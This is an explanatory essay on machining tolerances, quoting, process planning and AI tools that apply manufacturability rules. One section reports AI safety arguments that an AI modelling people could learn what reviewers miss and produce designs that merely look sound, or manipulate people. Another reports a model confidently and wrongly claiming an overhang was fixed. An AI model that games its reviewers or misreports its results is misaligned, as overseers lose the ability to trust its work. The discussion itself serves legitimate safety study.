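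Cutting edges also wear. If an edge loses 0.02 mm over its life and nobody corrects for it, the last shaft comes out 0.04 mm thicker than the first. A steady drift over that range has a standard deviation of 0.04/√12, or 0.012 mm. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so in Shop A the total standard deviation would rise from 0.008 to 0.014 mm, and the index would fall from 2.1 to 1.2 even with the average still centred. Changing the tool after half as much wear would raise the index to 1.7. The metal and the cutting speed largely determine how fast the edge wears, and the shop decides when to replace it. The bending of long cutters, described earlier, adds another error that varies with the force of the cut.

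The rest depends on upkeep and skill. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Process Capability* (2025) describes aerospace processes in which only one or two people knew how to get good parts from the machine. Carmakers would not count such a process as capable, however good the parts. The article adds that few firms outside the car industry can afford to match its standards. It advises small shops to write down the settings that work, agree with the customer on how to measure each dimension, and clamp the part as few times as possible. For example, a lathe that can finish both ends of a shaft in one clamping avoids the alignment error of a second.

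### A formula for ordinary accuracy

ISO 286 sorts tolerances into grades, numbered from IT01, the finest, to IT18. The 1988 edition builds most of them from a unit i, in micrometres, which depends on the diameter D in millimetres:

i = 0.45 D^(1/3) + 0.001 D

To keep the tables short, the standard groups diameters into steps and uses the geometric mean of each step's limits as D. A 25 mm shaft falls in the step from 18 to 30 mm, so D = √(18 × 30) = 23.2 mm and i = 1.31 µm. The tolerance for each grade is a fixed multiple of i.

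| Grade | Multiple | Calculated | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT6 | 10i | 13.1 µm | 13 µm |
| IT7 | 16i | 20.9 µm | 21 µm |
| IT9 | 40i | 52.3 µm | 52 µm |
| IT11 | 100i | 130.7 µm | 130 µm |

These figures are the full width of the range, so ±0.05 mm is 100 µm wide, which falls between IT10 and IT11. Six standard deviations come to 48 µm in Shop A, which just fits IT9, and to 120 µm in Shop B, which fits IT11. According to RoyMech's *ISO Hole and Shaft tolerances/limits*, makers of gauges and instruments use the grades up to IT6.

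The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls the formula "empirically derived", based on various national practices and on the premise that errors in a given process grow with size along a roughly parabolic curve. Because of the cube root, a shaft eight times as thick gets about twice the tolerance. The linear term has the form that thermal expansion would give, but no similar physical argument produces the cube root or its coefficient, 0.45. In grade IT7 the linear term amounts to 16 millionths of the diameter, which is how much steel grows when it warms by about 1.4 °C.

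Other parts of the system are conventions. From IT6 upwards, tolerances grow tenfold every five grades, so each grade is about 1.6 times as wide as the last. A 30 mm shaft gets 21 µm in grade IT7, but a 31 mm shaft falls in the next size step and gets 25 µm. Above 500 mm the standard switches to a different formula, 0.004D + 2.1, although the physics of turning doesn't change at that size. The formula began as an experiment and stayed because industry accepted it. For the largest shafts, about 3 m across, it gives an IT7 tolerance of 210 µm, where the cube-root formula would give 146 µm.

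Engineers Edge notes that the current edition has dropped the formulas. Like users of machining handbooks, engineers who buy it get the tables without the reasoning behind them.

### Drills, threads and moulded plastics

A 25 mm hole in grade H7 must have a diameter between 25.000 and 25.021 mm. The H means the range starts at the nominal size. A shop can drill the hole slightly small and finish it with a reamer, a tool that shaves the wall to an accurate diameter, and 25 mm reamers for H7 holes are stock items. A 25.3 mm hole is no harder to cut, but it may require a special-order reamer. If that reamer costs $150, it adds $15 to each part in a batch of ten and 1.5 cents in a batch of 10,000, so using standard sizes matters most for small orders.

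Threads depend even more on agreement between firms. The standard coarse thread on a 6 mm screw, M6, has a pitch of 1 mm, meaning it advances 1 mm per turn. A 6.3 mm thread with a 0.9 mm pitch would hold about as well, and a lathe could cut it, but no shop stocks the tap (the tool that cuts a thread inside a hole) and no ordinary nut would fit. Once firms agree on the angle and pitch of the thread, geometry determines the rest. For example, an M6 hole needs a drill of about 5 mm, which is the diameter minus the pitch.

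Drawings rarely give a tolerance for every dimension, so default tolerances apply to the rest. For a machined dimension of 25 mm, the medium class of ISO 2768 allows ±0.2 mm, twice Xometry's default of ±0.1 mm.

Moulded plastics need looser default tolerances because they shrink so much. Polypropylene often shrinks by 1 to 2.5%. The mould maker cuts the cavity larger than the part to allow for the expected shrinkage, but this can't correct for variation around that figure. If the cavity is sized for 1.5% and shrinkage varies between 1.3 and 1.7% with temperature, pressure and the batch of plastic, a 100 mm dimension varies by ±0.2 mm. ISO 20457, the international standard for moulded plastics, bases its tolerance groups on the material's shrinkage and stiffness, and on how much care the moulder agrees to take. It allows wider tolerances for dimensions that cross the joint between the mould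 halves, because the halves don't close in exactly the same position every time.

### Whether designers see a shop's figures

A large manufacturer could avoid generic defaults by giving designers its own measurements. In the late 1990s, Tata and Thornton surveyed 29 people at 14 car, aircraft, military and consumer-goods companies for *Process Capability Database Usage In Industry*. Of the respondents, 93% had a database of process capability, and 85% wanted to use it to set better tolerances on new parts. But on average, they had used the data to check a design before production on only 14% of critical projects. The survey went to people who worked with these databases or were experts in designing for variation, so use across industry was probably even lower.

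The databases also covered an average of only 24% of the parts that the companies made themselves. Factories usually filed the measurements by part number, which suits someone monitoring production. But a designer who wants to know how accurately the company can bore a 25 mm hole in aluminium would need to know which existing parts have such a hole. More than half of the respondents restricted access, and several manufacturing engineers kept designers out because they expected designers to misread the figures. Others reported that nobody required designers to look.

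*The Effective Use of Process Capability Databases for Design* (1999) adds that the databases displayed an average as a single point, without its uncertainty. A designer could not tell an index based on 30 parts from one based on 3,000, or a measurement of the right feature from a substitute.

Data from suppliers were harder to get. Only 58% of the companies with a database for their own parts kept one for suppliers' parts, and those databases covered an average of 22% of suppliers' parts. Half of the respondents received some of the data in handwriting. Suppliers feared that rivals would see their numbers. Also, 58% of respondents wanted the data in order to choose between suppliers, so a shop with a low Cpk, such as 0.83, had good reason not to share it.

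Academic work on tolerances largely ignored these problems. Tata and Thornton found 28 articles published in five journals between 1994 and 1999 whose methods required capability data and assumed that it existed.

Fifteen years later, Okholm, Rask and colleagues (2014), in *Improving process capability database usage for robust design engineering*, still saw obstacles to widespread use. They cite the 1999 survey for the low usage and did no new count, so their paper is weak evidence of how many designers had access by then. Without the data, they write, designers leave detailed tolerances until the design is nearly finished, and then set very tight ones that are difficult and expensive to hold. They proposed a new way to index the measurements and a simpler measure of capability, and tried them on a test database for an anemometer, which measures wind speed.

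### How a shop builds a quotation

A shop's estimate for a machined part starts with material and time. Let S be the cost of setting up the job, n the number of parts, M the material for each, R the shop's hourly rate, T the machine time in hours, s the share of parts it has to scrap, and m its margin. Then

price per part = (1 + m) × [S/n + (M + RT) / (1 − s)]

Suppose set-up and machining both cost $80 an hour. Set-up takes two hours, each part needs 15 minutes of machining and $8 of material, and the shop adds a 20% margin. With no scrap, the price per part is $226 for one part, $53 for ten, and $34 for a thousand. Set-up can matter even more for complicated parts. Lynwander says in *Gearbox Economics* that setting up the equipment for gearbox components takes far longer than machining them.

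Tolerance affects price through scrap. The next table gives the material and machine cost per good part for the two shops described earlier. Before scrap, that cost is $28.

| Tolerance | Scrap, Shop A | Cost, Shop A | Scrap, Shop B | Cost, Shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 mm | 0% | $28 | 1% | $28 |
| ±0.03 mm | 0% | $28 | 13% | $32 |
| ±0.02 mm | 1% | $28 | 32% | $41 |
| ±0.01 mm | 21% | $36 | 62% | $73 |

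Tightening the tolerance costs almost nothing at first and then a great deal. Both shops follow the same curve, but Shop B reaches the steep part at two and a half times the tolerance because its standard deviation is two and a half times as large. This is why guides can all include a threshold but give different numbers for it. The calculation's last figure for Shop B is too high, because the shop would rather send the shafts out for grinding than scrap three-fifths of them. The calculation also omits the cost of measuring every part. Researchers often fit curves to costs instead of deriving them, using exponential, hyperbolic and linear terms, according to Gear Technology's *Design method of system tolerances in cylindrical gearboxes*. The numbers in one such curve came from a survey.

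The hourly rate also depends on how busy the shop is. A batch of ten takes four and a half hours of work and $80 of material. A shop with an idle machine might accept as little as $21.50 per part, which covers the material and a wage of, say, $30 an hour. A busy shop that has to put off another customer might charge $120 an hour plus its usual margin, or $74.40 per part. That is about 3.5 times as much for the same material and hours of work.

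### How far quotes differ

Real quotes differ by even more than this. In *We Compared Prices From 9 Online CNC Services, Found $800+ Difference*, Khan and Obudho (2025) requested quotes for three copies of a stainless steel motor housing and received eight prices.

| Service | Price for three | Earliest delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Craftcloud | $177 | 10 days |
| RapidDirect | $252 | 15 days |
| Fictiv | $285 | 12 days |
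| eMachineShop | $317 | 20 days |
| Xometry | $388 | 12 days |
| CNC24 | $568 plus shipping | 24 days |
| Weerg | $701 plus shipping | 45 days |
| Protolabs | $1,047 | 10 days |

The highest price is almost six times the lowest. Speed doesn't explain the gap, since the cheapest and most expensive services both offered delivery in as little as ten days. Some of it may reflect quality or inspection, which Khan and Obudho could not judge because they didn't order the parts. The delivery addresses also differed, with European services quoting for Munich and the others for Chicago, and the prices generally left out import duties.

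Modern Machine Shop's *10 Reasons Why Machine Shops Vary So Much in Quoted Pricing* reports a tenfold range in quotes for identical machining work. The figure comes from research cited by MakeTime, a company that matched shops with customers. The reasons include spare capacity, local competition, better machines, a cleverer way to hold the part and plain mistakes. Another reason concerns tolerances, because a shop that knows the customer may know which details of the drawing don't matter, while a new supplier has to price all of them.

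Automated quoting hasn't removed price differences. The consultancy AMPOWER collected more than 5,000 instant quotes for 3D-printed parts from online marketplaces. Its *Additive Manufacturing Cost Calculator* reports that prices varied by a factor of 10 to 15 for two common plastics, nylon 12 and TPU, and by a factor of up to 80 for ABS parts printed from melted filament. AMPOWER's *Additive Manufacturing Part Cost and Pricing* gives a narrower, sixfold range for nylon 12 and TPU, from €0.20 to €1.20 per cubic centimetre, perhaps because it leaves out the most extreme offers.

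For printed metal, AMPOWER's *Cost Additive Manufacturing* found prices of €3 to €10 per cubic centimetre for aluminium and a narrower range of €5 to €7 for titanium. The aluminium range stayed wide even for large orders, so one-off set-up costs can't explain it. AMPOWER says aluminium offered suppliers the largest margins.

An instant quote may simply reflect what customers pay. Xometry says its quoting software combines the part's geometry with millions of data points from the market. Relations between firms also affect the price. In *Aerospace parts suppliers' reaction to online reverse auctions*, Emiliani and Stec (2004) found that buyers faced retaliatory pricing after holding auctions in which suppliers competed to offer the lowest price.

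### Break-even volume

The cheapest process for a part can change with the size of the order and the local wage. Take a small plastic bracket that a shop could either mill or mould. Milling needs 15 minutes of a worker's time, $5 of machine time and $2 of plastic. Moulding needs 30 seconds of a worker's time and $0.55 of machine time and plastic, but first the shop has to buy a mould for $8,800. Leaving aside the small cost of setting up the mill, moulding becomes cheaper once the order exceeds

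break-even volume = mould price / (milling cost per part − moulding cost per part)

| Wage | Milling, per part | Moulding, per part | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 an hour | $17.00 | $0.88 | 546 |
| $10 an hour | $9.50 | $0.63 | 992 |

For an order of 800 brackets, the high-wage shop should buy the mould, and the low-wage shop should mill the brackets. The designer then needs draft on the walls if the bracket is moulded and rounded pocket corners if it is milled, although it does the same job either way.

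Wages matter here mainly because both shops pay the same price for the mould. If the $8,800 price covers 120 hours of a toolmaker's work and $4,000 of other costs, a toolmaker earning $10 an hour could make the mould for $5,200. The low-wage shop's break-even volume would then fall to 586, close to the other shop's.

Cheaper machines also make 3D printing competitive for larger orders than before. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the average price of a 3D-printing system fell by 51% between 2001 and 2011, after adjusting for inflation.

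### When machine time decides

Even so, a good argument for teaching costs without mentioning firms is that designers usually want to know which of two designs is cheaper, and the hourly rate may not change the answer. A part that needs twice as much machine time as another costs about twice as much to machine, whether the rate is $40 or $120 an hour.

Physics often determines the ratio between the times two parts take to make. Cutting steel takes about 2 joules per cubic millimetre, so removing 100 cm³ takes at least 40 seconds on a 5 kW machine at full power and 20 seconds on a 10 kW machine. Aluminium takes about a third of the energy, and so a third of the time on either machine. A moulded wall twice as thick takes four times as long to cool at any moulder. *Additive manufacturing cost estimation for buy scenarios* builds simple cost models from suppliers' quotations for laser-printed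 parts, for engineers who know little yet about the final design, which suggests that prices depend partly on the part.

This argument is compatible with large price differences between shops, because one shop could charge six times as much as another for everything. Khan and Obudho priced only one housing, so we can't tell from their figures whether the services would agree on which of several parts was cheapest.

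The ranking can reverse when a tolerance comes close to what a shop can hold. Suppose one design takes 30 minutes to machine with a tolerance of ±0.05 mm, and another takes 20 minutes but needs ±0.01 mm. With the same $80 rate and $8 of material, Shop A would spend $48 on the first design and $44 on the second. Shop B would spend $49 on the first and $91 on the second, so its customers should choose the slower design.

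## Process plans written without naming a machine

Software that plans how to make a part has to keep facts about the part separate from facts about the shop, or somebody has to redo the plan whenever the work moves to another machine. In 1994, Algeo found that many firms still relied on planners to adjust general values from handbooks, vendors' catalogues and company databases to suit their own machines.

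These sources were difficult to turn into software. Vendors described similar machines by different attributes, so the machines were hard to compare. Each in-house database usually served a single program, such as a cutting-speed calculator. Handbooks listed suitable machines under each process, but planners can choose only among the machines their firm has. Algeo therefore wanted a classification that starts from the machine, so that a planner could look up a three-axis machining centre and see that it can mill, drill and bore.

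A description that seems general can also include a machine's accuracy. Algeo reproduces part of a program by Khoshnevis and colleagues for choosing how to make a hole. The excerpt lists a tolerance of ±0.0001 inch (0.0025 mm) for grinding without naming a grinder. A shop with a worn grinder could not hold that tolerance, so the program might approve a hole that the shop can't make.

### The two-stage model

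Chip makers found a cleaner way to separate the process from the machine. Paul Penfield of MIT proposed it in 1984, and Algeo describes it from a 1990 paper by McIlrath and Boning. The two-stage model splits each manufacturing step in two:

machine settings → conditions at the wafer → change in the wafer

An equipment model predicts the temperature, gas pressure and other conditions that a machine's settings produce around the wafer. A process model predicts what those conditions do to the wafer and requires no information about the machine.

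Boning (1991), in *Semiconductor Process Design*, gives the example of a furnace that heats a wafer in oxygen to grow a layer of silicon dioxide, an insulator. The operator selects recipe 210, a number that means nothing on another factory's furnace. The furnace then follows a schedule of temperatures and gas pressures that turns 20.9 nm of silicon into 47.4 nm of oxide. The oxide is thicker because it takes up 2.27 times as much room as the silicon it replaces.

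The process model for this step is a well-known formula. Oxygen has to pass through the existing oxide to reach fresh silicon, so growth slows as the layer thickens. On a bare wafer, the thickness x after a time t satisfies

x² + Ax = Bt

A and B depend on the temperature and the gas, and the formula contains nothing about the furnace. An engineer can therefore pick a thickness, solve for the time, and send the temperature, gas and time to any factory, which then works out its own furnace settings.

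The furnace still affects how much the thickness varies. In Boning's example, loading and unloading the wafers 50% faster left the average thickness at 47.4 nm but raised the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 nm. The process model can predict the average for every factory, but the tolerance a factory can promise depends on its equipment.

### The same split in moulding

Suppose two shops, C and D, mould the same polypropylene part with a wall 2 mm thick. The melt enters at 240 °C, the part can come out once the middle of the wall has cooled to 90 °C, and both shops make one part every 12 seconds. Water running through channels in the steel mould carries the heat away. The channels are 11 mm behind the surface in Shop C's mould and 28 mm behind it in Shop D's.

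The equipment model predicts the temperature of the mould's surface. If heat flows into each face at a rate q per unit of area, and the steel between the surface and the water has thickness s and conductivity k, the surface is warmer than the water by

qs/k

For this part, the heat flux q is about 27 kW/m², and the thermal conductivity k of a typical mould steel is about 30 W/(m·K). The process model is the cooling formula from the section on wall thickness. The formula uses the mould's surface temperature but not the position of the cooling channels.

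| | Shop C | Shop D |
|---|---|---|
| Mould surface warmer than the water by | 10 °C | 25 °C |
| Water temperature for a 40 °C surface | 30 °C | 15 °C |
| Cooling time with a 40 °C surface | 6.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Cooling time with 30 °C water | 6.3 s | 7.4 s |

If Shop D used Shop C's setting of 30 °C, its parts would take 17% longer to cool. Both shops could follow an instruction to keep the mould's surface at 40 °C.

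Boning warns that the two models separate cleanly only when the wafer has little effect on its surroundings. In moulding, the hot plastic warms the mould, so the separation is only approximate. If Shop D made a part every 8 seconds instead of every 12, heat would reach the steel 50% faster. The surface would then be about 37 °C warmer than the water, so the shop would need water at 3 °C to keep the surface at 40 °C.

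Milling is harder to separate from the machine because the cutting force, which depends on the metal and the depth of cut, bends the cutter and changes the cut. A process model for milling therefore needs to include the stiffness of the shop's tools. Algeo reports that König and Knop found grinding impractical to predict from physics in the early 1990s, partly because describing the surface of a grinding wheel took so much data. Fitting a statistical model to production measurements was easier, but such a model may not hold for another shop's grinder.

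FABLE, a language developed at Stanford for describing chip processes, required a complete chain from settings to results. Engineers had to specify conditions for every change in the wafer, and settings for all those conditions. Boning says this made the language hard to use, because nobody ever knows a process completely. MIT's format let engineers fill in only what they knew.

### Plans for an unknown supplier

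A company that buys parts from other firms can't assume that a supplier has any particular machine. In 2004, Kulvatunyou, Wysk and colleagues proposed a plan format for this situation, the Resource Independent Operation Summary. The buyer states which operations the part needs, which must come before others, and which alternatives are acceptable. The supplier's software then assigns machines and tools, chooses cutting speeds and estimates the cost. MOSIS divided the work similarly when it translated designers' abstract chip layers for each foundry.

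A process plan that names no machine leaves the supplier many choices. Suppose a part needs three accurate holes, and the client lets the supplier make them in any order and finish each drilled hole by reaming or boring. If the supplier completes one hole before starting the next, there are six possible orders and eight combinations of finishing methods, or 48 ways to follow the plan.

A process plan that starts with "drill" names no machine, but the client has still chosen drilling. Protolabs mills most of its holes, so the plan would needlessly exclude its usual method. A drawing that gives only the size and tolerance of each hole avoids this, but leaves all the planning to the supplier.

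Deja and Siemiatkowski say that planning programs often produce plans regardless of which machines are available, because they aren't connected to the shop's scheduling. *A true generative CAPP system for DFM application to machined components* says that most planning programs assume the design is feasible, so they can't determine whether a given factory could make it.

### STEP-NC and G-code

Most milling machines take their instructions in G-code, a list of movements with a speed for each. Suppose a shop mills a 60 by 40 mm pocket with a 10 mm cutter. On the finishing pass, the code moves the cutter's centre around a 50 by 30 mm rectangle. Another shop running the same code with an 8 mm cutter would get a 58 by 38 mm pocket. Most controllers can correct for the cutter's radius, but they can't replan the cuts or avoid another shop's clamps, because the code doesn't describe the part.

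Five-axis work is even harder to move between machines. Some machines tilt the table and others tilt the cutter. When a table tilts by 30 degrees, a point 100 mm from its pivot moves about 52 mm, and the cutter has to follow it. A machine that tilts the cutter needs quite different movements for the same cut.

STEP-NC, an international standard (ISO 14649), was meant to solve this problem. A STEP-NC file describes features, such as a pocket and its dimensions, and operations, such as roughing the pocket or finishing its walls. The controller can then calculate movements for its own machine. A related version, AP-238, fits STEP-NC into STEP, a wider family of standards for exchanging product data. According to Control Engineering's *CNC Programming*, an AP-238 file can also include tools, clamps and toolpaths, so it may still contain details that apply to only one shop.

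The magazine describes a trial with an aerospace part that needed a five-axis machine. Software translated a 2,077 KB file of cutter positions into a 2,305 KB AP-238 file. The resulting machine code was 560 to 1,304 KB, and the whole process took 20 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The AP-238 file was slightly larger than the original, so it probably contained all the cutter positions. If so, the trial showed that machines could share a file, but not that a controller could plan the cuts itself. The standard's committee had decided to start with process information and add information about the part as adoption and technology allowed.

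GE Fanuc, which makes controllers, supported the STEP-NC standard and demonstrated it at trade shows. Cutting Tool Engineering (2006) said that adoption would depend on how users, machine makers and software companies responded. Each group had reason to wait for the others, since a controller that reads STEP-NC is of little use to a shop whose software can't write it.

Fourteen years later, G-code, by then nearly sixty years old, was still the typical language for programming machine tools, according to *The State of Integrated CAM/CNC Control Systems* by Lynn, Helu and colleagues. They partly blame closed, proprietary controllers, which make it hard for manufacturers to add new capabilities to their machines.

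Shops also have a workable alternative to STEP-NC. Their planning software calculates a toolpath in a general form, and a program called a post-processor converts it into code for a particular machine. Novedge's *Design Software History*, a blog by a software reseller, says that post-processors make up for a controller's limits and build in the shop's own conventions. Replacing post-processors would mean finding those conventions and writing them down again. Because the code fixes the machine's movements, a shop that has already made good parts with a program also knows exactly what the machine will do next time. A controller that plans its own cuts might do something different after a software update.

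### Capability sheets that go out of date

A supplier can adapt a general plan only if it knows what its machines can do. A capability sheet can become outdated because machines change with use. Afsharizand (2019), in *Manufacturing Process Planning Based On Machining Capability Profiles*, explains that they deteriorate through wear, vibration and mistakes such as choosing the wrong cutting conditions. A plan based on a machine's nominal accuracy can then be impossible to carry out, or can produce parts outside their tolerances.

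The lathe in Shop A from the previous section, for example, made shafts with a standard deviation of 0.008 mm, so at a tolerance of ±0.03 mm it would scrap about 1 shaft in 5,700. If wear raised the standard deviation to 0.012 mm, it would scrap 1 in 80. The capability sheet would still give the old figure unless somebody measured the lathe again.

Afsharizand's solution was CAPPable, a planning program developed at the University of Bath. It uses STEP-NC to describe each machine, stores the machine's current errors in a capability profile, and plans from those errors instead of the nominal figures. Afsharizand reports that this made planning more effective, and extended the program to help choose where to place a part on the machine. Placement can matter because machines often wear unevenly, so a part may come out more accurately at the less-used end of the table. In an earlier paper, Afsharizand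 et al. (2014) argued that capability profiles could help small firms use their existing machines efficiently.

The profile's figures are uncertain when they come from small samples, so a shop may scrap many parts before it notices gradual wear. The shop can also test the machine directly. Algeo describes an American standard, ASME B5.54, that includes tests of how accurately and repeatably a machine moves to a position. The 1993 edition didn't cover the machine's vibration, which affects chatter.

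Chip makers have had the same trouble with the equipment that prints patterns on wafers. *Application of adaptive equipment models to a photolithographic process* (1992) describes a program that compares a model's predictions with measurements of wafers still on the production line, and refits the model to the machine when the errors become statistically significant. In the two-stage model, this kind of ageing affects only the equipment model. In Boning's example, silicon may build up inside a reactor from one run to the next, but the same temperature and gas still have the same effect on a wafer.

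### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even an up-to-date capability sheet omits much of what the people in a shop know. Brown and Ray, in *NBS AMRF Process Planning System*, describe work at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in the late 1980s. They say that in a conventional shop, several people each understand part of what the factory can do. Almost all commercial planning software of the time stored a standard plan for each family of parts, which an engineer edited for each new part. The plans recorded the engineers' decisions but not the expertise behind them, and many of those engineers were about to retire.

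Researchers hoped to preserve this expertise in programs that could plan a part from scratch. Brown and Ray called fully automatic planning "an elusive goal", and in their own system a person still chose the order of operations. A shop that can't write down its expertise can also lose it without any change to its capability sheet. For example, if the only machinist who can hold a thin part without bending it leaves, the shop can do less with the same machines.

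This seems to be a serious objection to teaching design for manufacture from written rules, but a designer may not need the machinist's knowledge if the shop plans the work. The designer can specify a pocket's size and tolerance and let the shop decide how to clamp the part.

The reply works well for knowledge about how to make a design, but less well for knowledge that would have changed it. A machinist might know that two small flat faces on the outside of a part would let an ordinary vice hold it, saving the cost of special jaws. Only the designer can add those faces, but the designer may never learn that they would help. Written records don't necessarily solve this. *Integrating precision machining process capability data into product feature design process* found that manufacturing data contained information critical to design, but not in a form designers could readily use.

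Shop experience can also be wrong. Algeo warns that it often reflects conditions that no longer apply. For example, a machinist who learned with steel cutters may still refuse to machine deep pockets that stiffer carbide cutters could cut.

Asking the shop to review a drawing is probably the best way for a designer to benefit from knowledge that nobody has written down, but each review covers only one design. Ten dimensions with two possible values each give 1,024 versions, far more than any machinist will agree to review. The designer needs general rules to narrow them down before asking.

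## AI systems that apply manufacturability rules

Researchers have started giving manufacturability rules to AI systems because a program can check 1,024 versions of a part in less time than a machinist takes to read one drawing. Many of these systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are trained on an enormous amount of text, which covers people and companies as well as metal and plastic. Some AI safety researchers would rather build an AI whose knowledge is limited to materials such as metal and plastic.

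### The case for an AI that doesn't model people

Under one such proposal, STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. A model that had little information about human behaviour would probably be worse at deceiving its users.

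In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with people judging the design before it is built. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good but isn't, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

The same thing could happen with brackets. Suppose 80% of an AI's designs are sound, and a reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Then 95% of the approved designs are sound. If the AI learns what this reviewer tends to miss, and the reviewer approves 80% of its faulty designs, that share falls to 83%, even though 80% of the AI's designs are still sound.

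Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. An AI that pursues the wrong goal by mistake could do more harm if it understands people well enough to manipulate them or find gaps in their security. A very detailed model of a person might even be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the proposal has drawbacks. It is hard to specify a useful task without describing what people want, and modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks well. A purely technical AI could still be valuable, for example in predicting how proteins fold, but it could not help with research on making AI safe for people. It might also speed up dangerous technology without matching progress in safety.

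They add that even abstract tasks, such as puzzles, reveal a little about whoever set them. Manufacturability rules vary widely in how much they reveal. The cooling time of a plastic wall reveals nothing about anyone's preferences. The 1 mm pitch of an M6 thread shows that firms agreed on it, and a minimum order reveals something about a particular owner's costs. How much an AI learns about people from such rules therefore depends on where its developers got them.

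### Revising parts for filament printing

*AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes parts to suit filament printers, which build objects from layers of melted plastic. Ordinary printing software can mark an overhang and add supports, but it doesn't change the part's shape. AgentsCAD reads a computer model of the part, finds the overhangs, and produces a revised model with a written report.

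The system uses plain code to measure every face and flag the overhangs. A neural network, trained on 59,665 parts, labels each face by the feature it belongs to, such as a pocket or chamfer, and gets 85% of the labels right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then selects what to change, and a second language model, GPT-4o, examines pictures of the result.

George and colleagues report one test in detail, on a birdhouse with two horizontal holes. The system turned the birdhouse on its side, which made one hole vertical, and changed the other to a teardrop shape with a pointed top. A recheck found no remaining overhangs, although GPT-4o could not judge the wall thickness from the pictures. Claude had proposed a different orientation, but another part of the system overrode it using a rule of thumb about holes. One test is not enough to estimate how often the system would succeed.

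The paper is unclear about the overhang threshold. The abstract gives 45 degrees, but the method section describes code that flags a face when its angle is zero or less. The birdhouse's holes have an angle of −90 degrees, so zero presumably means a vertical wall, and the code would flag any surface that leans outwards at all. George and colleagues drew on their own manufacturing experience to write Claude's instructions, which include thresholds for overhang severity, and revised the instructions when tests exposed mistakes. Neither 45 degrees nor zero comes from a calculation of heat or sagging.

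A threshold like this ends up in the shape of the part. If a printer can manage slopes down to an angle θ from the horizontal, the straight sides of a teardrop over a hole of radius r meet at a height

r / cos θ

above the hole's centre. For a hole 10 mm across, a 45-degree teardrop rises 2.1 mm above the original circle, while a 30-degree one rises only 0.8 mm. A shop with a better printer would get a taller point than it needs.

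Claude had more trouble with geometry than with printing knowledge. It could evidently state the 45-degree rule, but in early runs it had to work out rotations from a written description of the part, and it made mistakes. It once proposed turning a face by +45 degrees when the right answer was −30, then stated confidently that the overhang was gone. After George and colleagues gave it programs that calculate the rotation and recheck the part, these errors stopped in all their test cases.

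AgentsCAD also keeps a memory of earlier parts. George and colleagues suggest that it could learn, for example, that teardrops are unreliable on holes wider than 50 mm. That limit may well depend on the printer and the plastic, so the memory could fill up with rules that apply only to particular printers and plastics but aren't labelled that way. It could also preserve the system's mistakes, because it stores the system's own analyses and not the results of real prints, unless somebody adds them.

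### A network trained on a rule script

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini, 2026) presents a network trained on tables of dimensions and tolerances rather than text. Each row describes a rectangular block with a hole, a pocket or both, and the network predicts whether a shop could machine it.

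An ordinary neural network multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network passes each input through its own adjustable curve before adding:

output = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + φ₃(x₃) + …

It then feeds the outputs through more layers of the same kind. A designer can plot the curves to see how the prediction changes with, for example, the depth of a hole, which is hard to do with other networks.

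Deylami and colleagues generated 100,000 designs of each type, placing half close to the limits, where a small change could alter whether a design is makeable. The network scored best of the fifteen methods they compared. The AUC in the table is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen makeable design above a randomly chosen unmakeable one.

| Block with | Ways to fail | Accuracy | AUC | Unmakeable designs it accepted |
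|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hole | 20 | 97.6% | 0.992 | 3% |
| One pocket | 20 | 95.8% | 0.984 | 4% |
| A hole and a pocket | 252 | 89.6% | 0.941 | 14% |

These scores measure agreement with a script that Deylami and colleagues wrote to label every design. The script uses rules from standards, textbooks and other references, along with the cutter sizes that toolmakers sell. Some of its rules are process limits, such as the ban on sharp inside corners in a milled pocket. Others depend on toolmakers' catalogues, such as the one that rejects a pocket if no standard end mill is both thin enough for the corners and long enough for the depth.

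The network learned all these rules as one boundary between parts that can be made and parts that can't. It has no input for the shop's tools, so if a shop buys a longer cutter, somebody has to change the script and retrain the network. It has no input for the material either, so it gives the same result for the same shape in aluminium and steel, although several suppliers allow deeper pockets in aluminium.

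The script itself would score 100% on this test, and it could also identify the rule that a design broke. A network would be more useful if the labels came from real parts that shops had accepted or rejected, because nobody has a complete list of the rules behind those decisions. Deylami and colleagues also used the network to help revise one industrial part until a shop could make it, and the physical parts had the defects the network had predicted.

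This network was not trained on text, so it looks close to the sort of AI that Kumar and Garrabrant want. But it still contains facts about the tool market. Someone could find the deepest pocket it accepts for a given corner radius just by changing the depth and checking whether the network accepts the pocket. If each try halved the range, seven tries would locate a limit between 0 and 100 mm to the nearest millimetre, apart from the network's own errors.

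### Planning how to machine a brass part

Planning a machining job requires judging the finished shape and also making sure that each operation leaves the part in a state that suits the next one. Karvonen (2025) asked language models to plan the machining of a small brass part on a three-axis mill and a lathe, and reported the results in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, considered it a routine job. The part is 4.8 mm (3/16 inch) across and more than ten times as long, with threads, two flats and several small holes.

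Most of the models could not describe the part correctly from the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's features in about one attempt in four, so its plans are the best evidence of how well the models understood machining.

| What Gemini's plans did | What would go wrong | Knowledge that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the long, thin rod with standard techniques | The rod bends or chatters | Mechanics |
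| Clamped the end that needed a cross-hole | The clamp blocks the drill, even after the machinist turns it | Geometry |
| Turned a square shoulder right beside the clamp | An ordinary tool can't reach the corner | Geometry of the tool |
| Started a hole with a ¼ or ½ inch spot drill | The drill hits a nearby shoulder first | Geometry and tool sizes |
| Measured from the rough end of the bar | Features end up in the wrong place | How errors add up |
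| Let the finished part drop off the lathe | The fine brass threads may get damaged | Careful handling |

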